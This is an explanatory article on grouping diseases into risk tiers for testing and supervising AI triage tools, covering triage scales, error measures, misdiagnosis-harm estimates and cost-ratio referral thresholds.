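# Disease risk tiers in AI triage: how they are set and what they change in testing and oversight

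## Disease tiers, triage and the measures of error

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs to see a clinician, and where. Nurses and doctors do most of it, but artificial intelligence (AI) now does some, including chatbots that answer people at home and software that moves some X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue. One idea for testing and supervising these systems is to group diseases into low, medium and high risk tiers, according to how much harm they do if missed or treated late. A hospital or regulator could then require stronger evidence and closer human supervision when a system deals with heart disease than when it deals with colds.

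Two patients show why that might make sense. Humpherys and Jones (2026) invented the first patient, and an AI tool's output for the case, in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*. The patient arrives at an emergency department with chest discomfort, an unclear history and a normal examination. The tool names acid reflux as the most likely cause, with a probability of 52%, and gives a combined 30% to three dangerous causes: acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle), a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta. The second patient has a runny nose, and the tool names hay fever.

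Suppose the tool is wrong both times. The patient with the runny nose has a cold, takes an antihistamine for a few days and gets better anyway. The patient with the chest discomfort has a blocked coronary artery and goes home with antacids.

In an accuracy figure these are two equal mistakes. Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) on triage in Nigerian primary care, gives the formula:

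$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*]$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $y_i^*$ is the experts' answer for case $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's. The bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they differ. The test has 200 vignettes, which are written patient cases, so every mistake lowers the score by half a percentage point, whatever the patient had. *IyawoBench v2.0* therefore adds a safety figure, which is the share of the 100 vignettes calling for immediate referral that the model did not downgrade all the way to "treat here".

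### How triage works, and which AI does it

Nurses in 94% of US emergency departments triage with the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The scale mainly measures acuity, which is how urgently a patient needs care now, whatever the disease. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four steps. First, the nurse assigns level 1 to patients who need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as a breathing tube. Next, the nurse considers level 2 for patients who are likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources (blood tests, scans, a specialist's opinion) the visit will take. Two or more make level 3, one makes level 4 and none makes level 5. Finally, the nurse checks heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, which can move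 the patient to a more urgent level.

The handbook gives active chest pain that suggests acute coronary syndrome as an example of level 2. Its closest example to a runny nose is a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat, who is level 4 in a department that takes throat cultures and level 5 in one that does not. The level differs because the lower half of the scale measures expected work more than danger. The handbook also cites studies in which nurses assigned the right level under the scale's rules 59% of the time. These errors matter for AI because many tests use a clinician's level as the correct answer.

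Patients mostly encounter triage AI as a symptom checker, a website or app that asks questions and then recommends a level of care. Infermedica sells an engine for such tools, and its documentation, *Triage endpoint*, describes one design. The engine ranks the conditions that could explain the answers. It then sets the urgency using the severity of the most likely conditions, which serves as a crude disease tier, along with any alarming symptoms or risk factors.

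Chatbots replace the fixed questions with open conversation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public, on 7 January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that its errors can reach patients with no clinician in between. The use of AI in triage has grown much faster than the evidence for it. In Rwanda, a national service called babyl used AI to help triage patients in almost 3.9 million consultations from 2019 to 2023. But in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) found only four prospective studies with real primary care patients in the literature up to November 2025. All four studies tested tools that follow written rules, so none provides direct evidence about chatbots.

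Emergency departments use a different kind of software, which estimates who will deteriorate or need intensive care from what staff record on arrival. A systematic review by Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of such models. When patients who became critically ill were each compared with a patient who did not, the models gave the higher score to the one who became critically ill about 87% of the time.

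Radiologists often read scans in order of arrival, and imaging triage software moves the suspicious ones forward. The US regulation for this software, reprinted by FindLaw, covers devices that alert clinicians to time-sensitive images without removing any case from the queue. Faster reporting does not always lead to faster diagnosis. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly turned the reordering on or off each day for 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. The median time to a report was 34 hours with reordering and 47 hours without it. Patients with lung cancer got their diagnosis after 44 days instead of 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the hospitals had too little capacity to arrange the next scan sooner.

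### Counting errors in 1,000 patients

Most measures of error are calculated from one small table. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 patients have a serious disease, and a system flags some of the 1,000 for urgent care.

| | Serious disease | No serious disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the condition, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 882 of 980, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here it is only 18 of 116, or about 16%, so about five in six flags are false alarms even though sensitivity and specificity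 are both 90%.

Accuracy in the table is 90%. A system that never flagged anybody would score 98%, and would miss all 20 patients.

Positive predictive value also depends heavily on who takes the test. In the trial by Woznitza and colleagues, 0.6% of the chest X-rays led to a diagnosis of lung cancer. A system with the same 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for lung cancer would flag about 105 of every 1,000 such X-rays, and about 5 of those would be from people with lung cancer. The predictive value is lower because lung cancer is less common among people whose family doctor has ordered an X-ray, not because the software is less accurate.

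Some systems give a probability instead of a flag. For these, calibration also matters, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of a serious cause, about 30 of them have one. Calibration alone does not make a system useful. A program that assigned a 2% probability to every patient in the table would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell any of them apart. Humpherys and Jones make this point about any constant prediction equal to the prevalence. Ashour and El-Banna list poor reporting of calibration among the main weaknesses of the prediction studies they reviewed.

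Raising a triage system's sensitivity usually lowers its specificity, and systems given the same task can balance the two very differently. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, ran seven chatbots on the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki. Among other things, they compared the chatbots' judgments of whether each patient needed admission with the physicians' decisions. The instant version of GPT-5 identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom the physicians admitted, with a specificity of about 85%. Qwen 3 identified about 79%, with a specificity of about 57%. A hospital that relied on GPT-5 would send home many patients who needed admission, and one that relied on Qwen 3 could run out of beds because it admitted many patients who did not need them.

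Triage has more than two possible answers, so its errors have a direction and a size. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is advising more. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* has an example of each. The NHS 111 online symptom checker under-triaged acute angle-closure glaucoma, an eye emergency that can cause blindness, by recommending a call with a nurse. ChatGPT and Gemini over-triaged a kidney infection relative to the reference answer.

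How much under-triage a study finds depends on which cases it counts, so the same results can accurately produce very different figures. Alamoudi and colleagues describe a Finnish study that compared a symptom checker's advice with a nurse's for 877 patients. The two matched for 54% of patients, and the tool was more cautious than the nurse for 29% and less cautious for 17%. Yet the study put safe triage at 97.6%, because it counted advice as unsafe only when the nurse judged a patient urgent and the tool judged the same patient non-urgent or fit for self-care.

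A single accuracy figure does not show whether errors were over-triage or under-triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave 786 wrong answers, of which 763 were over-triage and 23 under-triage. If those counts were reversed, accuracy would be the same, but 763 answers would direct someone to slower care than they need.

Ashour and El-Banna project that, under their assumptions, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Someone who counted all errors equally would have to reject the AI, because even the largest reduction in misses is smaller than the smallest increase in false alarms. Most clinicians would probably want to know how bad the false alarms are before deciding.

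### A disease's tier, a patient's acuity, a device's class

People who write about medical AI often use "risk" without saying whether they mean a property of a disease, a patient or a device. The risk tier is a property of the disease and stays the same from one patient to the next, unlike a patient's acuity, which can change within minutes.

Asthma shows the gap between disease tiers and triage levels. One of the Emergency Nurses Association's examples of level 5 is a 42-year-old who has lost a rescue inhaler, has no symptoms and needs a new prescription. Someone having an attack severe enough to require a breathing tube is level 1, and any tier for asthma has to cover both patients. Lung cancer shows the opposite mismatch, because it kills more people than any other cancer, but a patient with a suspicious shadow on an X-ray can usually walk home. Under England's national lung cancer pathway,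 the patient should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably the same day. That is fast for cancer care but would be a long wait in an emergency department.

Infermedica stores a disease's severity separately from its triage level, so a severe disease does not always call for an ambulance. In its *medical concepts*, the sample entry for depressive disorder has a severity of "severe" and a triage level of "consultation", with a video call as the recommended channel.

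The legal risk class applies to the device. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Product Classification* database puts software that prioritises images of lesions in class 2, the middle of three. The regulation's definition of the wider group of triage software refers to "time sensitive" images and does not name a disease. Two products can share a class even if a miss by one is far more dangerous than a miss by the other.

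### An illustrative list

A simple three-tier list might look like this.

| Risk tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Common cold |
| Medium | Uncomplicated pneumonia, asthma |
| High | Coronary heart disease, lung cancer |

The table is only an illustration. There seems to be no standard list for all of medicine, and developers draw up their own, using criteria that differ between projects. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), a model that sorts chest X-rays into four tiers, nearly reverses the table's order. It puts pneumonia in the top tier, "urgent", along with a collapsed lung. A lung lesion, which may turn out to be cancer, is one tier lower, in "moderate". The designers were probably ranking how soon a doctor has to act on the image, which is closer to acuity than to the harm a disease does over its whole course.

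Other lists are narrower or more makeshift. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a test on real emergency chest-pain cases, reports a separate "dangerous-miss rate" for heart attack, clot in the lung, aortic dissection, collapsed lung and cardiac tamponade (fluid squeezing the heart). It leaves out lung cancer, which is reasonable for an emergency department. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) took its severe diagnoses from an older list based on senior dermatologists' views of who needs an urgent appointment, and its authors accept that another institution might define severity differently. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) sorts test questions into risk categories by keyword and gives each category a severity weight; its authors call the categories heuristic. Scores for "severe" cases in these works cannot be compared until someone has compared the lists.

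Agreement on tiers is greater within a single specialty. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics uses severity tiers for inherited disease, and *Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification* (2026) adapts such a scheme to 10,652 gene-linked clinical features. The top tier holds features that shorten life in childhood or cause intellectual disability. Features that shorten life in adulthood are in the second tier, where most coronary heart disease would fall.

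## How a disease is placed in a tier

Tier lists differ partly because the people who write them disagree about what makes a disease dangerous to miss. The criteria that matter are how bad the outcome can be, how much and how quickly a delay worsens it, whether treatment prevents the harm, and how often doctors miss the disease.

### Five criteria and four diseases

Severity is the most obvious criterion. A cold clears up by itself, while acute coronary syndrome and lung cancer often kill. Pneumonia is harder to place, because some patients recover at home on antibiotic tablets and others need a ventilator.

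The harm from a late diagnosis is separate from how deadly the disease is. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rare brain disorder, is always fatal and no treatment slows it, so a patient diagnosed a month late is no more likely to die of it than one diagnosed on the first day. In a heart attack, by contrast, heart muscle keeps dying for as long as the artery stays blocked. A lung tumour that a surgeon could have removed may spread until surgery no longer helps.

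Diseases also differ greatly in how quickly a delay causes harm. Newman-Toker, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rate of diagnostic errors and serious misdiagnosis-related harms*, reviewed the evidence on 15 dangerous diseases. They write that a delay of minutes probably matters for a tear in the aorta, where mortality rises by about 1% an hour, while a delay of up to six to nine months probably makes no difference for bowel cancer.

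Early diagnosis helps only if doctors can act on it. They can open a blocked coronary artery, give antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia and remove a small lung tumour. They can do much less once lung cancer has spread, which may be one reason late diagnosis of that disease does so much harm. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, cite studies that compared patients whose first diagnosis was correct with patients whose first diagnosis was wrong. A correct first diagnosis was associated with roughly a fivefold reduction in death or disability after a stroke caused by a clot, and a twofold reduction after a ruptured aortic aneurysm.

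How often doctors miss a disease depends on the doctors and their tests as well as the disease. The last row of this table gives the 2023 paper's estimates, which count a late diagnosis as a miss. The other entries are rough judgements from general medical knowledge.

| | Common cold | Pneumonia | Acute coronary syndrome | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic outcome | A week or two of discomfort | Death, mostly in old or frail patients | Death or heart failure | Death |
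| Effect of delay | Almost none | Moderate to large | Large | Large |
| Time before delay does harm | Not applicable | Hours to days | Minutes to hours | Weeks to months |
| Does treatment prevent the harm? | None needed | Usually | Often | Often if early, seldom if late |
| Share of cases doctors miss | No estimate | 9.5% | 1.5% (heart attack only) | 22.5% |

### Severity and urgency need separate scales

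Acute coronary syndrome and lung cancer are both severe, but acute coronary syndrome needs treatment within minutes or hours, while treatment for lung cancer can usually wait weeks. A triage system with a single danger score would have to treat them alike, either calling an ambulance for someone with a shadow on an X-ray or offering a clinic appointment to someone having a heart attack.

Other diseases are urgent without being among the most severe. Acute angle-closure glaucoma, the eye emergency that NHS 111 online under-triaged, can blind an eye very quickly, but it does not kill. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of US regulators, has a malpractice injury scale on which the loss of an eye scores 6 and death scores 9. Lung cancer is therefore more severe than glaucoma but less urgent, so a single ranking cannot reflect both severity and urgency.

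A hospital could use the severity scale to decide how much evidence to require before it lets a system handle a disease, and the urgency scale to decide how soon each flagged patient should be seen. *Cross-modal triage network* places pneumonia a tier above a lung lesion, which is a sensible order for deciding who is seen first. Using the same order to set evidence requirements would be a mistake, because it would set a lower standard of proof for software that looks for cancer.

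### Ratings, harm scales and keywords

The simplest way to assign severity is to ask physicians. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of about 1.3 million artificial patients, covering 49 diseases that cause cough, sore throat or breathing trouble. Each disease has a severity level from 1 to 5. The levels appear to be physicians' judgements, since doctors helped to build and review the medical knowledge base behind the dataset. The only explanation in the documentation is that a lower number means a more severe disease, so a developer cannot tell whether a level 1 disease kills more patients than a level 2 disease or just kills them sooner. The dataset was made with acute care in mind, so the levels may well mix severity with urgency.

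In their own experiments, Fansi Tchango and colleagues treated all 49 diseases as equally important. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022) later used the severity levels to score systems on how well they ruled severe diseases in and out.

Patient safety organisations have a different kind of scale, which staff use to grade incidents after they happen. The categories of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) run from no harm to death. The index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) runs from A (circumstances that could lead to an error) to I (an error that may have contributed to a death).

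Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, adapted such scales to test six small language models on 200 real questions from patients. Three other language models graded the risky statements in each answer from 0 to 5, using a rubric that mapped the grades to AHRQ's categories and took some of its examples from NCC MERP. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5, and suggesting a saline rinse scores 1.

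These grades describe one piece of advice or one patient's injury, whereas a tier has to describe a disease. The same kind of mistake can have very different outcomes. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 hospital patients. Nine of the 52 were unharmed, eight suffered minor harm, 30 moderate harm and five major harm. To set a tier from such grades, someone has to collect many missed cases of one disease and then choose whether to base the tier on the average outcome, the worst outcome or the share of patients above a certain grade.

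*MedBayes-Lite* uses keyword rules to weight exam questions rather than diseases. The rules cover 13 categories, with weights from 1.0 to 3.0, and a question can fall into several. Words such as "sepsis", "ICU" and "acute" put a question in a category with a weight of 3.0, and "diagnosis" and "most likely" put it in another category with the same weight. A question with none of the trigger words counts as routine and gets a weight of 1.0.

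This method takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it measures wording more than danger. A question about the most likely cause of a runny nose gets the same weight as one about sepsis. The common cold's official name in the International Classification of Diseases is "acute nasopharyngitis", so a question that uses that name would also get 3.0. The weights may be good enough for comparing two versions of a model on the same questions, but they would be a poor basis for deciding which diseases need closer supervision.

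### Counting the harm from missed diagnoses

Researchers can use sources such as incident reports, instead of opinions, to see what happened to patients whose doctors missed a disease. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* covers 128 reports of severe harm or death, including 18 about aneurysms of the abdominal aorta, 15 about bleeding inside the skull and eight about clots in the lung. These counts can't be used to calculate rates of missed diagnosis, because nobody knows how many patients with each disease were diagnosed correctly.

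The most ambitious attempt to supply the rates is a three-part project led by the neurologist David Newman-Toker. For the first part, *Serious misdiagnosis-related harms in malpractice claims* (2019), the team searched a database of US claims from 2006 to 2015 for the diseases behind most of the serious harm, meaning death or permanent disability. They chose the five most frequent diseases in each of three groups: vascular events (such as heart attacks, strokes and clots), infections and cancers.

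The 2020 paper then estimated how often doctors miss these 15 diseases, using 28 published studies of 91,755 patients. Few of the studies recorded what happened to the patients afterwards, so Newman-Toker and colleagues took an average from five general studies of diagnostic error, in which 374 of 1,216 errors (30.8%) led to serious harm. They adjusted this average for each disease with a severity weight from the malpractice claims.

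For the 2023 paper the team updated some of the miss rates and added the number of new cases a year, from a sample of 21.5 million hospital stays and from cancer registries. The calculation for a disease $d$ is a multiplication:

$$H_d = I_d \times m_d \times h_d, \qquad h_d \approx 0.308 \times w_d$$

Here $I_d$ is the number of new cases a year, $m_d$ is the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and $h_d$ is the share of those missed patients who die or become permanently disabled. The weight $w_d$ comes from the claims. Lung cancer has about 224,000 new cases a year and a miss rate of 22.5%, or about 50,000 missed cases. Its weight is 2.01, so about 62% of those patients die or become permanently disabled. That is roughly 31,000 people, close to the 32,000 in the 2023 paper.

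To include all other diseases, Newman-Toker and colleagues divided the total for the three groups by 0.758, the groups' share of serious harm in earlier clinical studies. They estimated that 795,000 Americans are seriously harmed each year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. About 371,000 of them die and 424,000 become permanently disabled. Infections account for 34.0% of the harm, vascular events for 28.6% and cancers for 13.2%. When the team counted only the main diagnosis of each hospital stay, the total fell to 549,000.

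The table shows four of the 15 diseases. The harm per 100 missed cases comes from the 2020 paper and everything else from the 2023 paper.

| Disease | New US cases a year | Share missed or late (range) | Seriously harmed per 100 missed | Seriously harmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% (1.0–2.2%) | 53 | 10,000 |
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% (9.5–27.3%) | 55 | 94,000 |
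| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% (2.3–14.3%) | 48 | 68,000 |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 22.5% (11.3–37.8%) | 62 | 32,000 |

These estimates are better evidence than a list of keywords, but they are least reliable for the harm per missed case, which a tier depends on. The differences between diseases in that column come entirely from malpractice claims, and people probably sue more often after some diseases than after others. The average of 30.8% is also uncertain, since the five studies behind it range from 16.3% to 55.0%, and three of them relied on errors that doctors or other staff chose to report. Some checks do support the estimates. For example, in a separate study of missed bleeds around the brain, 27 of 53 patients had died or were disabled a year later, which is close to the estimate for missed strokes.

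Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many of the 795,000 would have escaped harm with a prompt diagnosis. The figures therefore combine severity with frequency but don't show whether treatment would have helped. They also omit the harm from false alarms and unnecessary treatment. Errors can also stay hidden when several clinicians agree on the same diagnosis, as *Framing diagnostic error* points out.

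The project provides little information about the low tier because it was designed to study dangerous diseases. The common cold is in that tier because it is widely known to be mild, and no one has measured what happens when doctors miss it.

### Why a heart attack can rank below pneumonia

In the table, a missed heart attack is slightly more likely than a missed pneumonia to kill or disable the patient, but missed pneumonia seriously harms almost seven times as many people. The two diseases have similar numbers of new cases, so nearly all of the difference arises because doctors miss pneumonia about six times as often.

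Heart attacks used to be easier to miss. Newman-Toker and colleagues credit today's low miss rate to half a century of work on automatic reading of heart tracings, blood tests for damaged heart muscle and routine procedures for chest pain. A hospital that moved heart attacks to a lower tier because doctors rarely miss them might relax the precautions that keep the rate low.

The miss rate helps decide where to spend money on better diagnosis. If harm falls in proportion to misses, the figures above imply that halving the misses would spare about 47,000 people a year serious harm from stroke and about 5,000 from heart attack. A developer choosing a project should probably start with stroke. The tier should instead depend on what happens to a patient whose disease is missed, and by that standard heart attack and stroke belong in the same tier.

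A tier based on how often doctors miss a disease could also be wrong for AI, which may miss different patients. If a new chest-pain tool sent home 5% of patients with heart attacks, its miss rate would be about three times the 1.5% estimated for current care, even if heart attacks ranked low on a list of commonly missed diseases.

Some AI researchers already use the misdiagnosis figures to choose which diseases to predict. McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, cite the three groups as their reason for predicting cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) in intensive care patients. Pulmonary edema is not among the five vascular diseases in the US estimates, but they chose it because they judged it to be the main form of vascular disease in intensive care. Adjusting for the care setting is sensible,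 since missed cancers probably dominate in family practice, and missed infections and vascular events dominate in hospitals.

The choice of data matters as much as the setting. Among the malpractice claims, cancers made up 37.8% of the serious cases and infections 13.5%. In the 2023 national estimate, infections were the largest of the three categories at 34.0% and cancers the smallest at 13.2%. A hospital would rank cancer highest if it used its malpractice claims, but infection highest if it used the national estimate.

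### Where assignment breaks down

Raters often disagree, especially about questions that need clinical judgement. Doshi measured agreement among three AI judges, language models from different companies, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.71 on four kinds of statement that are fairly easy to recognise from their wording, such as doses and advice about when to seek care. It was only 0.19 on mentions of especially dangerous drugs and 0.31 on overconfident claims. Physicians might do better, but a rubric with written examples at several levels was clearly not enough to make the AI judges agree consistently.

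Expert review can also change the estimates substantially. The team first estimated that 0.8% of heart attacks were missed. Specialists thought this was too low, and the 2020 paper gives 2.2%, from a 1993 trial in which ten US emergency departments mistakenly sent home 19 of 889 patients with heart attacks. The 2023 paper gives 1.5%. The estimate for stroke doubled between the two papers, from 8.7% to 17.5%, although the earlier estimate had a narrow confidence interval of 8.0% to 9.3%.

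Cut points are often arbitrary. *MedBayes-Lite* counts a category as high severity if its weight is at least 2.5, which includes six of the 13 categories. A cut-off of 2.0 would include 11. Miss rates have the same problem, because someone has to decide how long a delay counts as a miss. In a study of 1,152 patients with blood clots in the veins, 19.9% waited more than a week for a diagnosis, but only 4.9% waited more than three weeks. For lung cancer, 37.8% of patients in one study had at least one missed opportunity for diagnosis, while in another 11.3% reported a delay and took more than 90 days to reach treatment. Comparisons between diseases are even less exact, because the definition of a miss can differ more. The 1993 trial counted a heart attack as missed if the patient was sent home from the emergency department, while the main estimate for lung cancer counted a miss if the patient's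 care took longer than guidelines allow.

Severity levels rank diseases but do not measure how much worse one is than another. Averaging them is therefore not a valid way to compare systems, because the result depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one system makes two errors at level 3 on a scale where 5 is worst, and another makes one error at level 1 and one at level 5. Both average 3. If the top level were numbered 20 instead of 5, the order would be unchanged, but the second system's average would rise to 10.5.

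Researchers treat severity ranks as quantities even when they know this is a mistake. Doshi takes the highest grade in each answer instead of adding the grades up, because severity is "ordinal, not additive", but then averages the grades across judges and compares models by their mean scores. A supplementary metric in *MedBayes-Lite* multiplies calibration errors by severity weights, which implies that a category with a weight of 3.0 is exactly three times as serious as a routine one. Such weights are legitimate if someone has estimated how much worse one error is than another, which is the purpose of a cost ratio, but they can't be derived from a ranking alone.

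Diseases whose danger varies from patient to patient are the hardest to place. On the insurance commissioners' scale, lung cancer that leads to the loss of a lung scores 6, and cancer that has spread to distant organs scores 8. Pneumonia also varies in severity. The 2023 paper counts only cases that led to a hospital stay, so its high figure for harm per missed case is not a reason to keep uncomplicated pneumonia out of the medium tier.

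Age, other illnesses and pregnancy also affect how dangerous a disease is. One of the artificial patients in *DDXPlus* is a 79-year-old smoker with chronic lung disease and a collapsed lung. A collapsed lung is much more dangerous for her than for a healthy 20-year-old, but the dataset gives it the same severity level for everyone, even though it adjusts each disease's frequency for age and sex. Chickenpox is usually mild in children, but in a pregnant woman it can cause severe pneumonia and harm the fetus.

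A developer can partly account for differences in risk within a disease by splitting it into several entries, such as a separate one for chickenpox in pregnancy. Age and pregnancy are easy to ask about. Splitting lung cancer by stage helps much less, because nobody knows the stage until the patient has a scan, which happens after triage.

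## Why a missed high-risk disease costs more, and when false alarms cost too much

Risk tiers rank diseases by harm. To turn that ranking into decisions about patients, someone has to choose a cost ratio, meaning how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. For a cold, the ratio is close to zero. For a heart attack, it is far above one, because an unnecessary referral usually means a few hours and some tests, while a missed case can be fatal. But a higher ratio leads to more referrals, and most of the extra patients will not have the disease.

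### From two costs to a referral threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has a serious disease, $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing it (a false negative) and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Sending the patient home risks a miss, with an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Referring the patient risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Referral is at least as good as sending the patient home when

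$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the referral threshold:

$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the result, so nobody has to put a price on a life or a wasted afternoon.

| Cost ratio (miss to false alarm) | Referral threshold | Patients referred per case found, if all are exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 2 |
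| 5 to 1 | 16.7% | 6 |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 100 to 1 | 1.0% | 101 |

Humpherys and Jones's hypothetical patient with chest discomfort had a 30% chance of a dangerous cause, although acid reflux was the most likely diagnosis. The threshold for referral is below 30% whenever a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, so a doctor who thinks a miss is even three times as bad should refer this patient. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

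Doctors have had versions of this formula for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds on the probability of disease for a doctor who can treat, test or do nothing. The doctor does nothing below the "testing" threshold, treats without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and tests in between. When no test is available, there is a single treatment threshold, $1/(1 + B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the referral formula with $B$ as the cost of a miss and $H$ as the cost of a false alarm.

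In this formula, the harm of a miss is only the benefit that treatment would have brought, which is very little for an untreatable disease such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a numerical example. A drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of users. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%, the rate of the side effect. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

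Counting harm that would have happened anyway overstates the harm from a missed disease. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients with a disease die despite prompt treatment, and 25 of every 100 die if doctors miss it. Misses then cause 15 deaths per 100 patients, not 25. Elkan found a similar error in a well-known set of bank loan data, whose cost table measured some entries from a different baseline than others. The national estimates by Newman-Toker and colleagues also include unavoidable harm, so using them directly as the harm from a miss would set the referral threshold too low.

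### Ten thousand patients

Whether a triage system is worth using depends on its accuracy and on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Suppose 10,000 patients use a system with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 100 of them (1%) have a serious disease. The system finds 95 cases, misses five and raises 990 false alarms among the 9,900 patients without the disease.

The table gives the total cost of three policies, with one false alarm as the unit.

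| Policy | Cost at 10 to 1 | Cost at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system | 5 × 10 + 990 = 1,040 | 5 × 20 + 990 = 1,090 |
| Flag nobody | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 100 × 20 = 2,000 |
| Flag everybody | 9,900 | 9,900 |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, this quite accurate system is slightly worse than flagging nobody. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the system is much better than flagging nobody. Flagging everybody becomes the least harmful policy only if a miss is more than 1,782 times as bad.

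Vickers and Elkin turned this kind of comparison into a standard method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, since that choice reveals how the patient weighs the two errors. The method then calculates the net benefit of a test or model:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} - (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence}) \times w$$

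Here $w$ is the odds at the threshold, $p_t/(1-p_t)$, which equals one divided by the cost ratio. Vickers and colleagues compare $w$ to an exchange rate because it converts false alarms into the same unit as cases found. At 20 to 1, the system above has a net benefit of 0.0095 − 0.099 × 0.05, or about 0.0046, equivalent to finding about 46 cases per 10,000 patients with no false alarms. At 10 to 1, the net benefit is −0.0004.

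A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with lines for intervening on everybody and on nobody. In this example, using the system has the highest net benefit of the three policies at thresholds between 0.06% and 8.8%. Those limits are the disease risks in the two groups it creates, 0.06% among unflagged patients and 8.8% among flagged patients. At a threshold of 9.1%, the average flagged patient's risk is too low to justify a referral.

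A system that gives a probability for each patient can do better, because its users can set the threshold to suit their cost ratio. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Developers often try to correct this by changing the mix of cases in the training data. Under Elkan's formula, a ratio of 10 to 1 would mean keeping only a tenth of the patients without the disease. He recommends leaving the data unchanged and applying the threshold to the probabilities afterwards, partly because rebalancing has little effect on some common methods. Applying the threshold afterwards also lets a hospital change its cost ratio without retraining the model.

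Poor calibration can undo this. If a model gives a 5% probability to patients whose true risk is 15%, a hospital with a threshold of 9.1% will send them home. Elkan suggests finding the threshold by experiment when a model ranks patients well but estimates their risks poorly. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, propose something similar for emergency triage. Clinicians would review a modest number of local cases and state their cost ratio, and the hospital would use the threshold that gives the lowest total cost on those cases. The hospital would need to recheck the threshold if the patients or the model changed.

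### England's 3% threshold for cancer

Few health services publish a referral threshold, but England has one for suspected cancer. *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026), a national guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), helps family doctors decide whom to refer urgently. Its recommendations generally require symptoms with a positive predictive value of at least 3%, meaning that at least 3% of patients with those symptoms have the cancer in question. Few recommendations in the previous guideline covered symptoms with a value below 5%.

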